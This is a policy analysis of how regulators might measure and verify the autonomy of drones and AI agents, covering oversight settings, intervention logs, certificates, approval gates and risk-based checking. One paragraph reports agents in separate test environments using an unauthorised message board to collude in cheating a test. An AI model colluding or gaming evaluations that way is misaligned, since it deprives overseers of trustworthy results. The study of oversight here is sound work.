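The Elios 2 did better than the Vesper in three of the five tests that both aircraft took and tied in a fourth, but the Vesper has the higher product. A plain average puts the Elios 2 narrowly ahead, so the choice of formula again reverses the order. The missing test matters more than the formula, since the Elios 2 would have a product of 0.95 without the endurance result.

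The testing also took a lot of work. Norton and colleagues report more than 230 tests on eight aircraft, and Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel's *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) adds over 100 from a later round. The 2022 report warns that updates may change how the aircraft perform, so a regulator would have to repeat some tests to keep the scores current.

### What a regulator can reproduce

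| Step | Could a second assessor get the same result? |
|---|---|
| Read features from a specification | Usually, though a test may contradict the brochure |
| Assign an autonomy level | Only with agreed definitions of planning and acting |
| Split a mission into subtasks | Not without a standard breakdown |
| Score the subtasks | Only where the scale has defined steps |
| Fill in missing results | Only with a published rule |
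| Choose weights | No, but the regulator can choose them once and publish them |
| Calculate the score | Yes, with a published formula |

The autonomy level may not be the easiest of these properties to agree on, although it looks that way. Hertel and colleagues use a definition in which a level 3 aircraft needs no human input during its mission. They rated the Parrot ANAFI level 3 because it can navigate, track a target and return home by itself. Two years later, the same laboratory treated it as fully remote-controlled in every test. An aircraft can have these functions and still need a pilot for most of a particular job.

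A regulator could solve many of the other problems by publishing a standard set of tasks for, say, power-line inspection, along with the scales, the weights and a rule for missing tests. Assessors would then get much the same score. But manufacturers could use the published weights to find the easiest way to raise that score. Gyagenda and Roth object that some autonomy metrics are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The Vesper, for example, had two smart behaviours. With the researchers' weights and the weighted product, adding two more would lift it from sixth place to second, even if they were only new ways of circling a building to film it.

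### A short profile instead

The alternative is to report a few properties separately. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) already defines a score for each ALFUS axis as well as a combined one, and NIST suggests that a buyer could specify a minimum level on each axis. For a regulator, a profile of an invented delivery drone might look like this:

| Property | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention time share | 0.4%, from 900 flight hours |
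| Planning by people | Landing sites only |
| Response to a lost link | Lands at a prepared site, in 20 of 20 tests |
| Conditions covered | Suburbs in daylight, wind up to 10 metres per second |

Each entry includes its own evidence, so an official can see that the 20 tests support a weaker claim than the 900 hours might suggest. Someone who sets staffing rules can use the first line, and someone who reviews emergency procedures can use the third. The last line serves the same purpose as the other axes in ALFUS. A washing machine's profile would show that it needs no help washing clothes, so readers could distinguish it from a drone that needs no help flying over a city.

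A profile doesn't rank drones, which is a drawback for an official who has to choose one approval process for each. The official can set a minimum for each property instead of adding the scores up. If the minimum is 4 out of 10, Drone Y passes on both routine flight and faults, while Drone X fails on faults however well it handles routine flight. This fits NIST's suggestion that risk grows with the gap, on any of the axes, between what a mission requires and what the machine can do. Buyers who want a ranking can still apply their own weights to the published entries.

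Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and both drones would fail if it were 6. But the regulator and the manufacturer would then argue about how well a drone should handle faults, and they can test how well it does. The manufacturer of Drone X would also know what to fix.

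## AI agents: inspecting code or recording interventions

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They act through software tools that let them, for example, search the web, edit files or send email. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools. Tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only reading or analysing data, made up 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

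*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways for people to supervise such an agent. The agent may wait for approval before every action that could matter, act first and show its results for review, or work alone until it meets a warning sign such as an irreversible step. Whoever runs the agent can choose a different arrangement for each tool or task. An assessor can therefore read the chosen settings or record how often people step in, and regulators face the same choice with drones. Researchers have tried both methods on agents.

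### Reading the settings

Cihon and colleagues inspected programs built with AutoGen, a free software framework for making agents, and graded five attributes. Two of them, actions and environment, concern what the agent can affect. The other three concern oversight: how the agent's parts take turns (orchestration), when it consults a person, and what people can see of its work (observability). Each attribute has three grades, and an inspector can usually find the grade from one or two settings. The environment grade depends partly on whether the agent runs inside a container, a sealed-off area of the computer.

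| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Running code is switched off | Running code is off, but the agent can call set functions | Nobody has switched off running code |
| Environment | Container, no web browser | Container with a web browser | No container |
| Orchestration | At most one automatic round | A fixed limit above one | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Consults a person after every step | Consults a person about when to stop, or a mixture | Never consults a person |
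| Observability | A display for users | Logs | Neither |

Three researchers graded ten applications this way, with the overall kappa of 0.64 mentioned earlier, and then settled on a consensus. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa varied considerably between attributes. The last column below is a rough estimate of how often two raters gave the same grade, assuming that individual raters used each grade about as often as the consensus did.

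| Attribute | Applications graded lower / middle / higher | Kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

The raters probably agreed about actions almost as often as about orchestration. Kappa is much lower for actions because eight of the ten applications got the same grade, so raters would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement is only slightly reassuring, because a regulator needs inspectors who can pick out the exceptions, and two exceptions are too few to show that these raters could.

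The raters also had difficulty rating actions, because the AutoGen settings may not cover everything an agent can do. Developers often add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. When rating observability, the raters found it hard to distinguish a log that helps a programmer from a display that lets a user follow what is happening.

Even the attribute for human involvement, on which the raters agreed fairly well, can be hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, GraphRAG and Dream Team, as each having one component that consults a person and others that run without one. But the raters' consensus was to give GraphRAG the lowest grade for this attribute and Dream Team the highest.

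The grades also depend on defaults. An application gets the highest grade for actions if its developer leaves the setting unchanged. If AutoGen's maintainers changed the default, the same application code could behave differently, and an inspector using the old table would grade it wrongly. Defaults matter because most of the ten developers kept them. One exception was Composio, whose developers consistently turned off the container.

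### Approving every click

Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several ways of finding information.

For example, both agents might buy a train ticket. The first asks for approval before each of 30 clicks, the last of which pays. The second runs a dozen searches, chooses a train and asks for approval once, before paying. The first agent depends more on its user, who must respond 30 times. But both users can stop the payment, the only step that costs money. The first user can also correct the search along the way, though someone who has just approved 29 harmless clicks may not look closely at the thirtieth.

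The first agent is therefore less autonomous if the rating measures dependence on people. For a rule meant to prevent serious mistakes, the two may be equivalent, or the second may be safer. Cihon and colleagues suggest looking more closely at which actions need approval. That seems right, because a single grade for "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish approval before a click from approval before a payment.

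### What Anthropic recorded

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the fullest figures on how people supervise agents. It draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, and on complete sessions of Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic sells. Each session consists of turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

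| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier period or newer users | Later period or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

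The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session is the closest equivalent to a falling intervention rate for drones. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so staff were probably not just neglecting it. But sessions vary in how much work they involve, just as flights vary in length. The average could fall because the agent improved, because staff learned to write better instructions, or because they split their work into shorter sessions. Anthropic's employees also know the product unusually well, so other companies might record quite different numbers.

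The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the change was not purely due to better models, and that people could already have delegated more than they did. The median turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

These results come from samples so large that chance hardly affects them, which is a great advantage over a drone trial. The analysis of why people interrupt the agent, for example, used 500,000 interruptions. But the interruptions are harder to interpret. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. About 19%, however, came from users who had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Like many of the takeovers in California's driverless cars, these interruptions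 don't show that the machine had failed.

The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it requested a password or other access. In this reference, an answer that changes what the agent does next is an intervention even though the user didn't interrupt, so a count of interruptions alone would omit all this help.

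### Why interruptions can rise as people delegate more

Experienced users approved more work automatically and interrupted more often. The two trends don't seem to conflict if users can also intervene without interrupting.

Suppose an agent proposes ten actions and the fourth is a mistake. A new user, who has to approve each action, approves three and rejects the fourth, which makes four decisions and no interruptions. An experienced user turns on automatic approval, sees the agent begin the fourth action and stops it, which is one decision and counts as an interruption. The experienced user has delegated more but has a higher interruption rate.

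Experienced users' turns may also contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. If new users matched the novices and experienced users matched the experts, 100 turns would contain 500 actions and five interruptions for new users, and 1,200 actions and nine interruptions for experienced users. Experienced users would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action, at 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions compared with 1 for new users. This is only an illustration, because experience with the product is not the same as expertise in the task. But a regulator who compares intervention rates should check that the unit of operation means the same thing in both groups.

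Other explanations are possible. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who found the agent frustrating may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a group that was more willing to delegate from the start. New users had to approve each action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

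That default has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its individual and team plans normally start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A regulator tracking manual approvals would probably see a sharp fall that month, even if the agent needed as much correction as before. Anyone using such figures over several years therefore needs a dated record of the defaults.

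### Who holds the logs

Only Anthropic can calculate most of these figures, because it holds the logs. For privacy reasons, even its own researchers could not read the underlying conversations, so they had its language model, Claude, classify them. They checked the classifications against internal data where they could, and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Their estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop is therefore probably too high.

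Anthropic also sees only part of what its customers build. It cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into sessions, and cannot tell whether someone reviews an agent's work afterwards. The customer may have that information, but then no single company has the complete record. A drone operator is better placed to keep a complete record because it employs the pilots and runs the control station.

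Outsiders have less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information, without testing how they behaved. Twenty-three were entirely closed source, so outsiders could not inspect their code as Cihon and colleagues did with AutoGen applications. For 12 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found either no way for customers to monitor use or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

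Public records can answer some narrower questions. Stein's catalogue shows which tools exist and how often people download some of them, and it was part of a trial project with British financial authorities to track payment tools. But a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool, and Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not on which tools it has. Researchers could also count interruptions in SWE-chat, a public dataset of programming sessions with agents, though its users may not be typical.

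An outsider can therefore check a published setting but not the fall from 5.4 to 3.3. A regulator could require the logs and apply its own definition of an intervention to them. If the conversations are confidential, an auditor could apply that definition on the company's premises. Without either kind of access, the regulator would have to rely on the company's own classification, as California's DMV did.

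### Autonomy certificates

Another approach is to have someone test an agent before its release and certify how much it does without its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, much as the scales for vehicles do:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
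| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is blocked or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch and switch the agent off, but not direct it |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design decision, so a developer can keep a very capable agent at level 1 by making it wait for instructions, or put a simple one at level 5 by letting it run unattended.

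To get a certificate under the proposal, a developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body, which might be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes. The certificate states the maximum level for a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the developer changes any of these, they have to renew the certificate, though a minor change could go through a quicker review.

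Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and becomes more involved each time until the agent passes. A log of what the user did then determines the level.

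This could take a lot of work. OSWorld, for example, has 369 computer tasks, so placing an agent at level 1 would take 1,845 attempts over five rounds, with a user standing by in four of the rounds. Testers can save time by starting at the level they expect. Another AI agent can also act as the standby user, which would be cheaper, but it might not behave as a person would.

The result also depends heavily on the pass mark. For example, an agent might complete 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It would be at level 5 if the pass mark were 65%, level 4 if it were 80%, and level 3 if it were 90%. A regulator would have to set the tasks and the pass mark before it could compare two certificates.

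A more serious problem is that the assisted evaluation partly measures competence. An agent that never asks its user anything and often deletes the wrong files would fail the first round, so the test could place it well below level 5, although in ordinary use it would carry on deleting files with nobody involved. The low level would give false reassurance. The certifying body could avoid this by separately checking whether the agent is designed to depend on its user, which it is if it waits for a reply when nobody answers. An agent that carries on without a reply lacks that dependence, however badly it performs.

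In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil also distinguish what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. They object that Feng and colleagues give no procedure for assessing an agent's abilities or how serious its mistakes would be. In their scheme, an agent's technical ability limits how much autonomy it can have. The company then decides how much to allow within that limit, based on the risk and whether people can undo the agent's actions, so even a capable agent might have to work under supervision. The scheme is a sensible way to decide what to permit, but someone still has to check that the agent stays within its permission.

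A certificate would also have to specify which mode of the product it covers. When Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' levels to the 30 agents, many products spanned several levels. In one product, ordinary chat was at level 1 and a research mode was between levels 3 and 5. Tools for building business agents were often at level 1 or 2 while a customer set up the agent, and between levels 3 and 5 once the agent was running.

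A further difficulty is that Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. A level 1 agent could take all its instructions from a level 5 agent, with no person involved in the work of either. A regulator who wants to know how much the agents depend on people would have to rate them together as one system, for the same reason that a drone's rating should include its ground software.

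### Mandatory gates per decision

*Molecular LLM Agents* proposes rating autonomy by the ratio of mandatory human gates to consequential decisions, instead of by levels. A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work cannot continue until a person acts. Watching the agent, reviewing its results afterwards, setting limits at the start and having an emergency stop don't count, because the agent can work without them.

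If the software always stops for a signature before an experiment, an assessor can find that gate in the code or the written procedure and run a short test to confirm that the work stops. The number of consequential decisions is harder to establish in advance, because the agent may choose its own steps. With the same two gates, an agent that makes 10 such decisions on an easy task scores 0.2, and one that makes 50 on a hard task scores 0.04. If the software asks for approval whenever a certain kind of action comes up, the number of gates also depends on the task. An assessor can calculate the ratio of gates to decisions entirely from the design only if the workflow has fixed steps.

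Someone also has to decide which decisions are consequential. Anthropic's study of expertise used a model to list every meaningful decision in a session's log and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The study measured who made each decision, not where the agent had to wait, but a regulator could use the same kind of list for the denominator of the ratio. The regulator would need to check a sample by hand, because a model that listed more trivial choices would make every agent look more autonomous.

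In the train-ticket case, counting every gate gives the agent that asks before each click a strange score of 30, because it has 30 gates and only one consequential decision, the payment. Counting only the gates before consequential decisions gives both agents a score of 1. This reflects the user's equal control over the payment in both cases, but leaves out the other 29 times the first agent needs its user.

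A low ratio can also hide an important gate. AutoLabs, an agent that prepares instructions for laboratory equipment, corrects its own drafts, but a person must verify the result before the equipment runs. If it made 20 consequential decisions and had only that gate, it would score 0.05, which looks close to full autonomy. But *Molecular LLM Agents* classes AutoLabs as a computational agent rather than one that runs physical experiments because of that check. A list of the gates and what each one controls would be more useful than the ratio alone.

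### When settings and behaviour differ

An inspector can read every setting correctly and still misjudge how an agent operates. In AutoGen, for example, an agent set to consult a person after every step would get the lowest autonomy grade. But Cihon and colleagues explain that a developer can also give the agent an automatic reply, so that it continues after a delay if nobody answers. It could then work through every step alone while the user is asleep.

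Users also change settings. Before Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, new users had to approve each action, but 25% of interactive sessions started with approval requests bypassed. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a broad class of commands. An assessor who rated the product by its default would have been wrong about many sessions.

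A control can also fail without anyone changing its settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate that was supposed to reserve certain decisions for people. The gate depended on another program and silently stopped working when that program was missing. An inspector reading the configuration would not have noticed the failure, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

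Even a gate that works may add little human judgment. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

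Anthropic published these results to justify its new default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. They might have been more careful with their own files. The decline during a session is still worrying for any rule that relies on frequent approvals, such as one requiring a remote pilot to confirm every change of route. Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them, which suggests that people pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger.

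In its February study, Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic benefits from rules that let its agents work for longer, but its evidence supports the advice against requiring approval of every action. The advice about monitoring and intervention is harder to apply. Staufer and colleagues found two web-browsing agents that gave users no easy way to steer them once a task had begun, and an inspector could discover this in minutes. But it would take a trial to find out whether a user of some other agent would notice a problem in time.

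*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes evidence for such a trial. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent is in effect more autonomous than its settings indicate. An assessor should therefore record how long people take to approve requests, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they catch mistakes planted as a test. The software should block each planted action before it can do harm. If the agent hands work to a person, the assessor should also measure how long that person takes to respond and to gain competent control. Drone regulators need the same two times for a remote pilot.

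Testing one agent at a time may not be enough either. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test.

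## Matching the depth of checking to the risk

A regulator could learn a lot about any system from long trials, planted mistakes and unannounced visits, but is unlikely to have the resources to use them for every application. Most applicants need only a document check and a short test, provided the regulator can identify the ones that need more.

European drone regulators already vary the depth of their checks, using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS released version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA adopted a modified version in September 2025. SORA rates the risk of an operation rather than the drone's autonomy, but a regulator can use the same approach to decide how much proof an autonomy claim needs.

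### How SORA sets the amount of proof

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. A drone that could hit more people has to go out of control less often, and its operator has to prove more.

The operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the density of people below. Safeguards such as a parachute can lower this class. An air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. A table then converts the two classes into a SAIL, from I to VI.

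A delivery drone two metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, starts in ground risk class 6 when it flies over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. The operator gets one point of credit because most people are indoors and another for a parachute, which lowers the class to 4. In air risk class b, the operation is then at SAIL III. Without the parachute, it would be at SAIL IV.

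The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, including ones for maintenance, crew training and the radio link. The table shows how many objectives fall at each level of robustness and what proof EASA expects for the drone's design.

| SAIL | No proof required | Low | Medium | High | Proof of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Designer's declaration |
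| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Designer's declaration |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Designer's declaration |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 | EASA design verification report |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | EASA type certificate |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | EASA type certificate |

The largest change in who checks the design comes between SAIL III and IV, where national authorities stop relying on the designer's own claims and EASA examines the design. However, operators who claim high robustness for a parachute, or for the system that keeps a runaway drone inside its area, need an EASA report on that feature even at SAIL I.

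### How good a safeguard is and how well it is proved

A safeguard's robustness is the lower of its integrity, meaning how well it reduces the risk, and its assurance, meaning how certain the regulator can be that it does. An excellent parachute supported only by a declaration therefore has low robustness, as does a poor parachute with extensive independent test reports.

EASA's version has three levels of assurance:

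- For low assurance, the applicant declares that the safeguard is good enough. The authority may ask for the evidence later.
- For medium assurance, the declaration must refer to the evidence. The applicant also has to submit that evidence, unless it followed a method EASA has published.
- For high assurance, the authority or a body it designates verifies the safeguard before approval.

The original text, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), is stricter about medium assurance. The applicant always provides supporting evidence, typically from tests or operations, and the authority confirms that it exists. In both versions, applicants must have the evidence even if nobody asks to see it.

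EASA has also reduced the checks for the simplest flights. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the authority may check only a table showing how the operator meets each requirement if the pilot keeps the drone in sight and the SAIL is no higher than II. The authority can then approve the operation without receiving the operations manual.

In July 2026 the CAA set out three routes for Britain, starting on 1 October. According to sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026), an operator may submit a declaration, submit all its evidence, or agree on a method of proof with the CAA, collect the evidence and then declare the result. For example, Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM* reports that a low level of protection against runaway drones needs only a declaration, while a medium level needs an agreed method. Agreeing on the method first would be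 especially useful for intervention rates, because the result can depend so much on how an intervention is defined.

### Why a SAIL is not an autonomy rating

JARUS designed SORA for all levels of automation. A hand-flown drone and an identical drone that flies itself would get the same SAIL over the same suburb, because the calculation doesn't include how much of the flying the pilot does.

A drone could have a perfect record under SORA and still depend heavily on people. EASA treats an operation as in control as long as the crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger. If a pilot had to rescue a drone every ten minutes, and always did so with a planned procedure, the operation would still count as in control.

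The pilot's role matters later in the process. Some of the 17 objectives concern the crew's fitness to fly, recovery from human error and the design of the controls. EASA's 2025 application form also has a new field for the maximum number of aircraft one pilot may control. But an operator could meet all these requirements with either of the two drones.

A regulator could use the SAIL as a rough guide to how much harm a wrong autonomy rating might do. It could also separate each claim about autonomy from the evidence for it. The claim "Our pilots intervene for less than 1% of flight time" might rest on the company's word, on 900 hours of its own logs, or on logs that an outsider has checked. How much a regulator should rely on the claim depends on which of these supports it.

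### A procedure in four stages

1. The applicant states what the pilot does and whether the pilot can intervene. An official compares this with the manual and the control station, and notes the SAIL.
2. An inspector tests the statement in a short demonstration, for example by cutting the link or creating a harmless fault.
3. If the operation is high-risk, or the demonstration leaves the result in doubt, the applicant runs a trial and hands over the intervention logs.
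4. After approval, the regulator audits a sample of flights.

SAIL IV is a sensible place to start treating operations as high-risk, since EASA already requires independent proof of the design at that level. Borderline cases can occur at any SAIL. For example, an applicant might claim that its pilots don't need to watch the screen, even though its drone raised the alarm for only nine of ten planted faults. Another might ask to fly 20 drones per pilot after its pilots barely coped with 20 in a simulator.

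A trial is useful only if its result could change what the regulator does. There is no reason to pay to distinguish drones that need help once per 100 hours from those that need it three times unless the staffing rule differs between them, for example because it changes at two.

The savings could be large. Suppose 100 companies apply, and each document check costs €2,000, each demonstration €8,000 and each trial €60,000. Document checks and demonstrations for all 100, with trials for only 15, would cost €1.9 million. Trials alone for all 100 would cost €6 million.

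### When a trial is worth its price

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before a choice the value of information. For a trial, a simple version is:

average saving = share of claims that are false × share of false claims the trial detects × cost of a wrong approval

In this invented example, a claim is false if the drone needs more human help than the applicant says. Approving a false claim costs €500,000 on average, in crashes, repairs and cancelled flights. The trial costs €60,000 and detects 80% of false claims.

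| | 20% of claims are false | 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving | 0.20 × 0.80 × €500,000 = €80,000 | 0.05 × 0.80 × €500,000 = €20,000 |
| Cost of the trial | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Net result | gain of €20,000 | loss of €40,000 |

The trial is worth buying if 20% of claims are false, but not if 5% are. The break-even point is 15%, which is €60,000 ÷ (0.80 × €500,000).

The calculation assumes that the regulator would approve every claim without a trial, and that detecting a false claim avoids the whole €500,000. It counts each euro equally, whether the applicant, the regulator or an injured bystander pays it. The €60,000 has to cover every cost, including delay, and could easily be too low. For example, 3,000 hours of pilots' time at €40 an hour would cost €120,000 and raise the break-even point to at least 30%.

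It also assumes that the trial never rejects a true claim. If the trial rejected 10% of true claims, and each mistake cost the applicant €300,000 in lost business, these mistakes would cost €24,000 on average when 80% of claims are true. The €20,000 gain would become a €4,000 loss.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much harm a wrong approval does, which is why the SAIL matters:

| Cost of a wrong approval | Share of false claims at which a €60,000 trial breaks even |
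|---|---|
| €100,000 | 75% |
| €500,000 | 15% |
| €2 million | 3.75% |
| €10 million | 0.75% |

By the same arithmetic, the demonstration should come before the trial. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and the €8,000 demonstration catches ten of them without rejecting any true ones. It saves an average of €50,000 per applicant. Ten of the remaining 90 claims are false, or about 11%, so a trial would now save only about €44,000 per applicant and would no longer be worth its €60,000 cost. But if a wrong approval cost €2 million, the trial would still save about €178,000. In practice it might save less, because false claims that survive a demonstration could be harder to detect in a trial.

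### When nobody knows how many claims are false

A regulator with a new scheme won't know whether 5% or 20% of claims are false, and finding out from trials is expensive. If it ran trials for 30 randomly chosen applicants and detected three false claims, its best estimate of the rate would be 12.5%, allowing for the false claims the trials missed. But the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 33%. The trials would have cost €1.8 million, and the regulator still wouldn't know whether the rate was above or below 15%.

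Demonstrations are a cheaper source of evidence because every applicant has one anyway. If demonstrations catch half of all false claims and two of 100 applicants fail, the original share of false claims was probably about 4%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 14%. That whole range is below the break-even point, so the regulator could skip trials for ordinary cases of this kind.

That conclusion depends on the demonstrations catching half. Inspectors could check this by running the same demonstration on drones with deliberately weakened software and counting how many it catches. They would have to repeat the test as manufacturers learned what to expect.

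SORA began with less data than this. EASA describes its list of 17 objectives as the accumulated experience of many experts, and it plans, according to its explanatory note, to collect usage and accident data from operators. An autonomy scheme could reasonably start with expert judgment too, as long as the regulator published its assumed error rates and revised them when the results came in.

### Staying just below a threshold

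If trials were required only for 11 or more drones per pilot, many operators would apply for ten. That can be acceptable, because a pilot with ten drones has less to do. Likewise, adding a parachute to get from SAIL IV to SAIL III makes the flight safer if the parachute works. The problem arises when an applicant changes the paperwork without changing the operation.

SORA's designers expected some of this. The protection an operator needs against runaway drones depends partly on the average density of people in a ring of land around the flight area. An operator could move the ring and change the average by extending the flight area over land it doesn't intend to use. EASA tells operators not to do this, and JARUS tells authorities to notice and prevent it.

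An autonomy scheme would need a similar rule against artificial descriptions of the pilot's role, along with some random trials below the threshold. But rare random trials are a weak deterrent. If the regulator picked one in ten applicants and the trial detected 80% of false claims, a dishonest applicant would have an 8% chance of getting caught. The applicant would save €60,000 by avoiding a compulsory trial, so getting caught would have to cost €750,000 to outweigh the saving, even if the regulator paid for the random trials. Losing its permit might cost a national delivery company that much, but a firm with two drones might just close.

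Picking half of the applicants closest to the threshold would work better. The chance of detection would rise to 40%, and the necessary penalty would fall to €150,000.

### Small firms

A €60,000 trial costs €300 per drone for an operator with 200 drones and €30,000 per drone for an operator with two. Paperwork can also be a burden. According to a company statement in sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization* (2026), the operator, the manufacturer and the Spanish authority worked intensively for nearly a year. This was Spain's first approval at that level, so later ones may well be quicker.

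The value-of-information calculation often favours small firms. Two drones fly far fewer hours than 200 drones, so wrongly approving them should usually do less damage. If the expected damage were €50,000, a trial could save at most €40,000 on average, even if every such claim were false. In that case, the regulator should rely on the demonstration and later audits. A small firm that wants to fly over crowds is different, because a single crash could do as much harm as one by a large firm.

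Several firms can also share the cost of proof. UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* allows applicants to rely on an aircraft that already has a certificate called a SAIL Mark. The delivery company Manna received the first SAIL Mark for SAIL III in July 2026. It expects its later applications to need less technical assessment, according to sUAS News' *Manna Becomes First to Receive a SAIL III Mark Certificate* (2026). If a manufacturer paid €60,000 for a trial and 30 small operators bought the drone, the trial would cost €2,000 per operator.

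Shared test results are more useful for assessing the aircraft than the people who operate it. EASA lets operators use a designer's flight tests only if the tests covered the operator's full range of conditions and followed the same procedures and crew training. Intervention rates also depend on the pilots, so each operator would still need a demonstration with its own staff.

### Problems that appear only after approval

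A drone may pass every check in June but need far more help in December because the wind is stronger, the software has changed or the experienced pilots have left. Audits are the main way to find such problems. They also give declarations some credibility, because operators keep much of the evidence behind low-assurance claims in their own files unless somebody asks for it.

An audit can be worth buying when a trial is not. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a €10,000 audit catches 80% of them, but only after a fifth of the damage has happened. The average saving is 0.05 × 0.80 × €400,000 = €16,000, which is more than the audit costs. The trial would lose €40,000 in the same circumstances.

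The regulator should choose the flights at random so the operator cannot prepare them. If 2% of flights contain an intervention the operator failed to log, reviewers need to watch 149 flights to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these flights. Reviewers should also look at every unplanned landing. If logged interventions have doubled, or an update changes when the drone raises an alarm, the operator should repeat the demonstration and, if necessary, go on to a trial.

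Authorities can also limit how long a rating lasts. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) gives operators in this category two-year approvals, after which they must reapply. In Britain, sUAS News reports that operators must keep their evidence for three years after an approval ends, so investigators can still examine an old claim if a problem is discovered late.

The one serious limit of audits is that the public has already borne some of the risk by the time anyone reads the logs. That may be acceptable for a survey drone over farmland, where the first sign of trouble is likely to be a broken propeller. Over a crowded city, the first sign could be a death, so the regulator should require the trial beforehand, or let the operator start with a few drones over farmland and collect the logs there.
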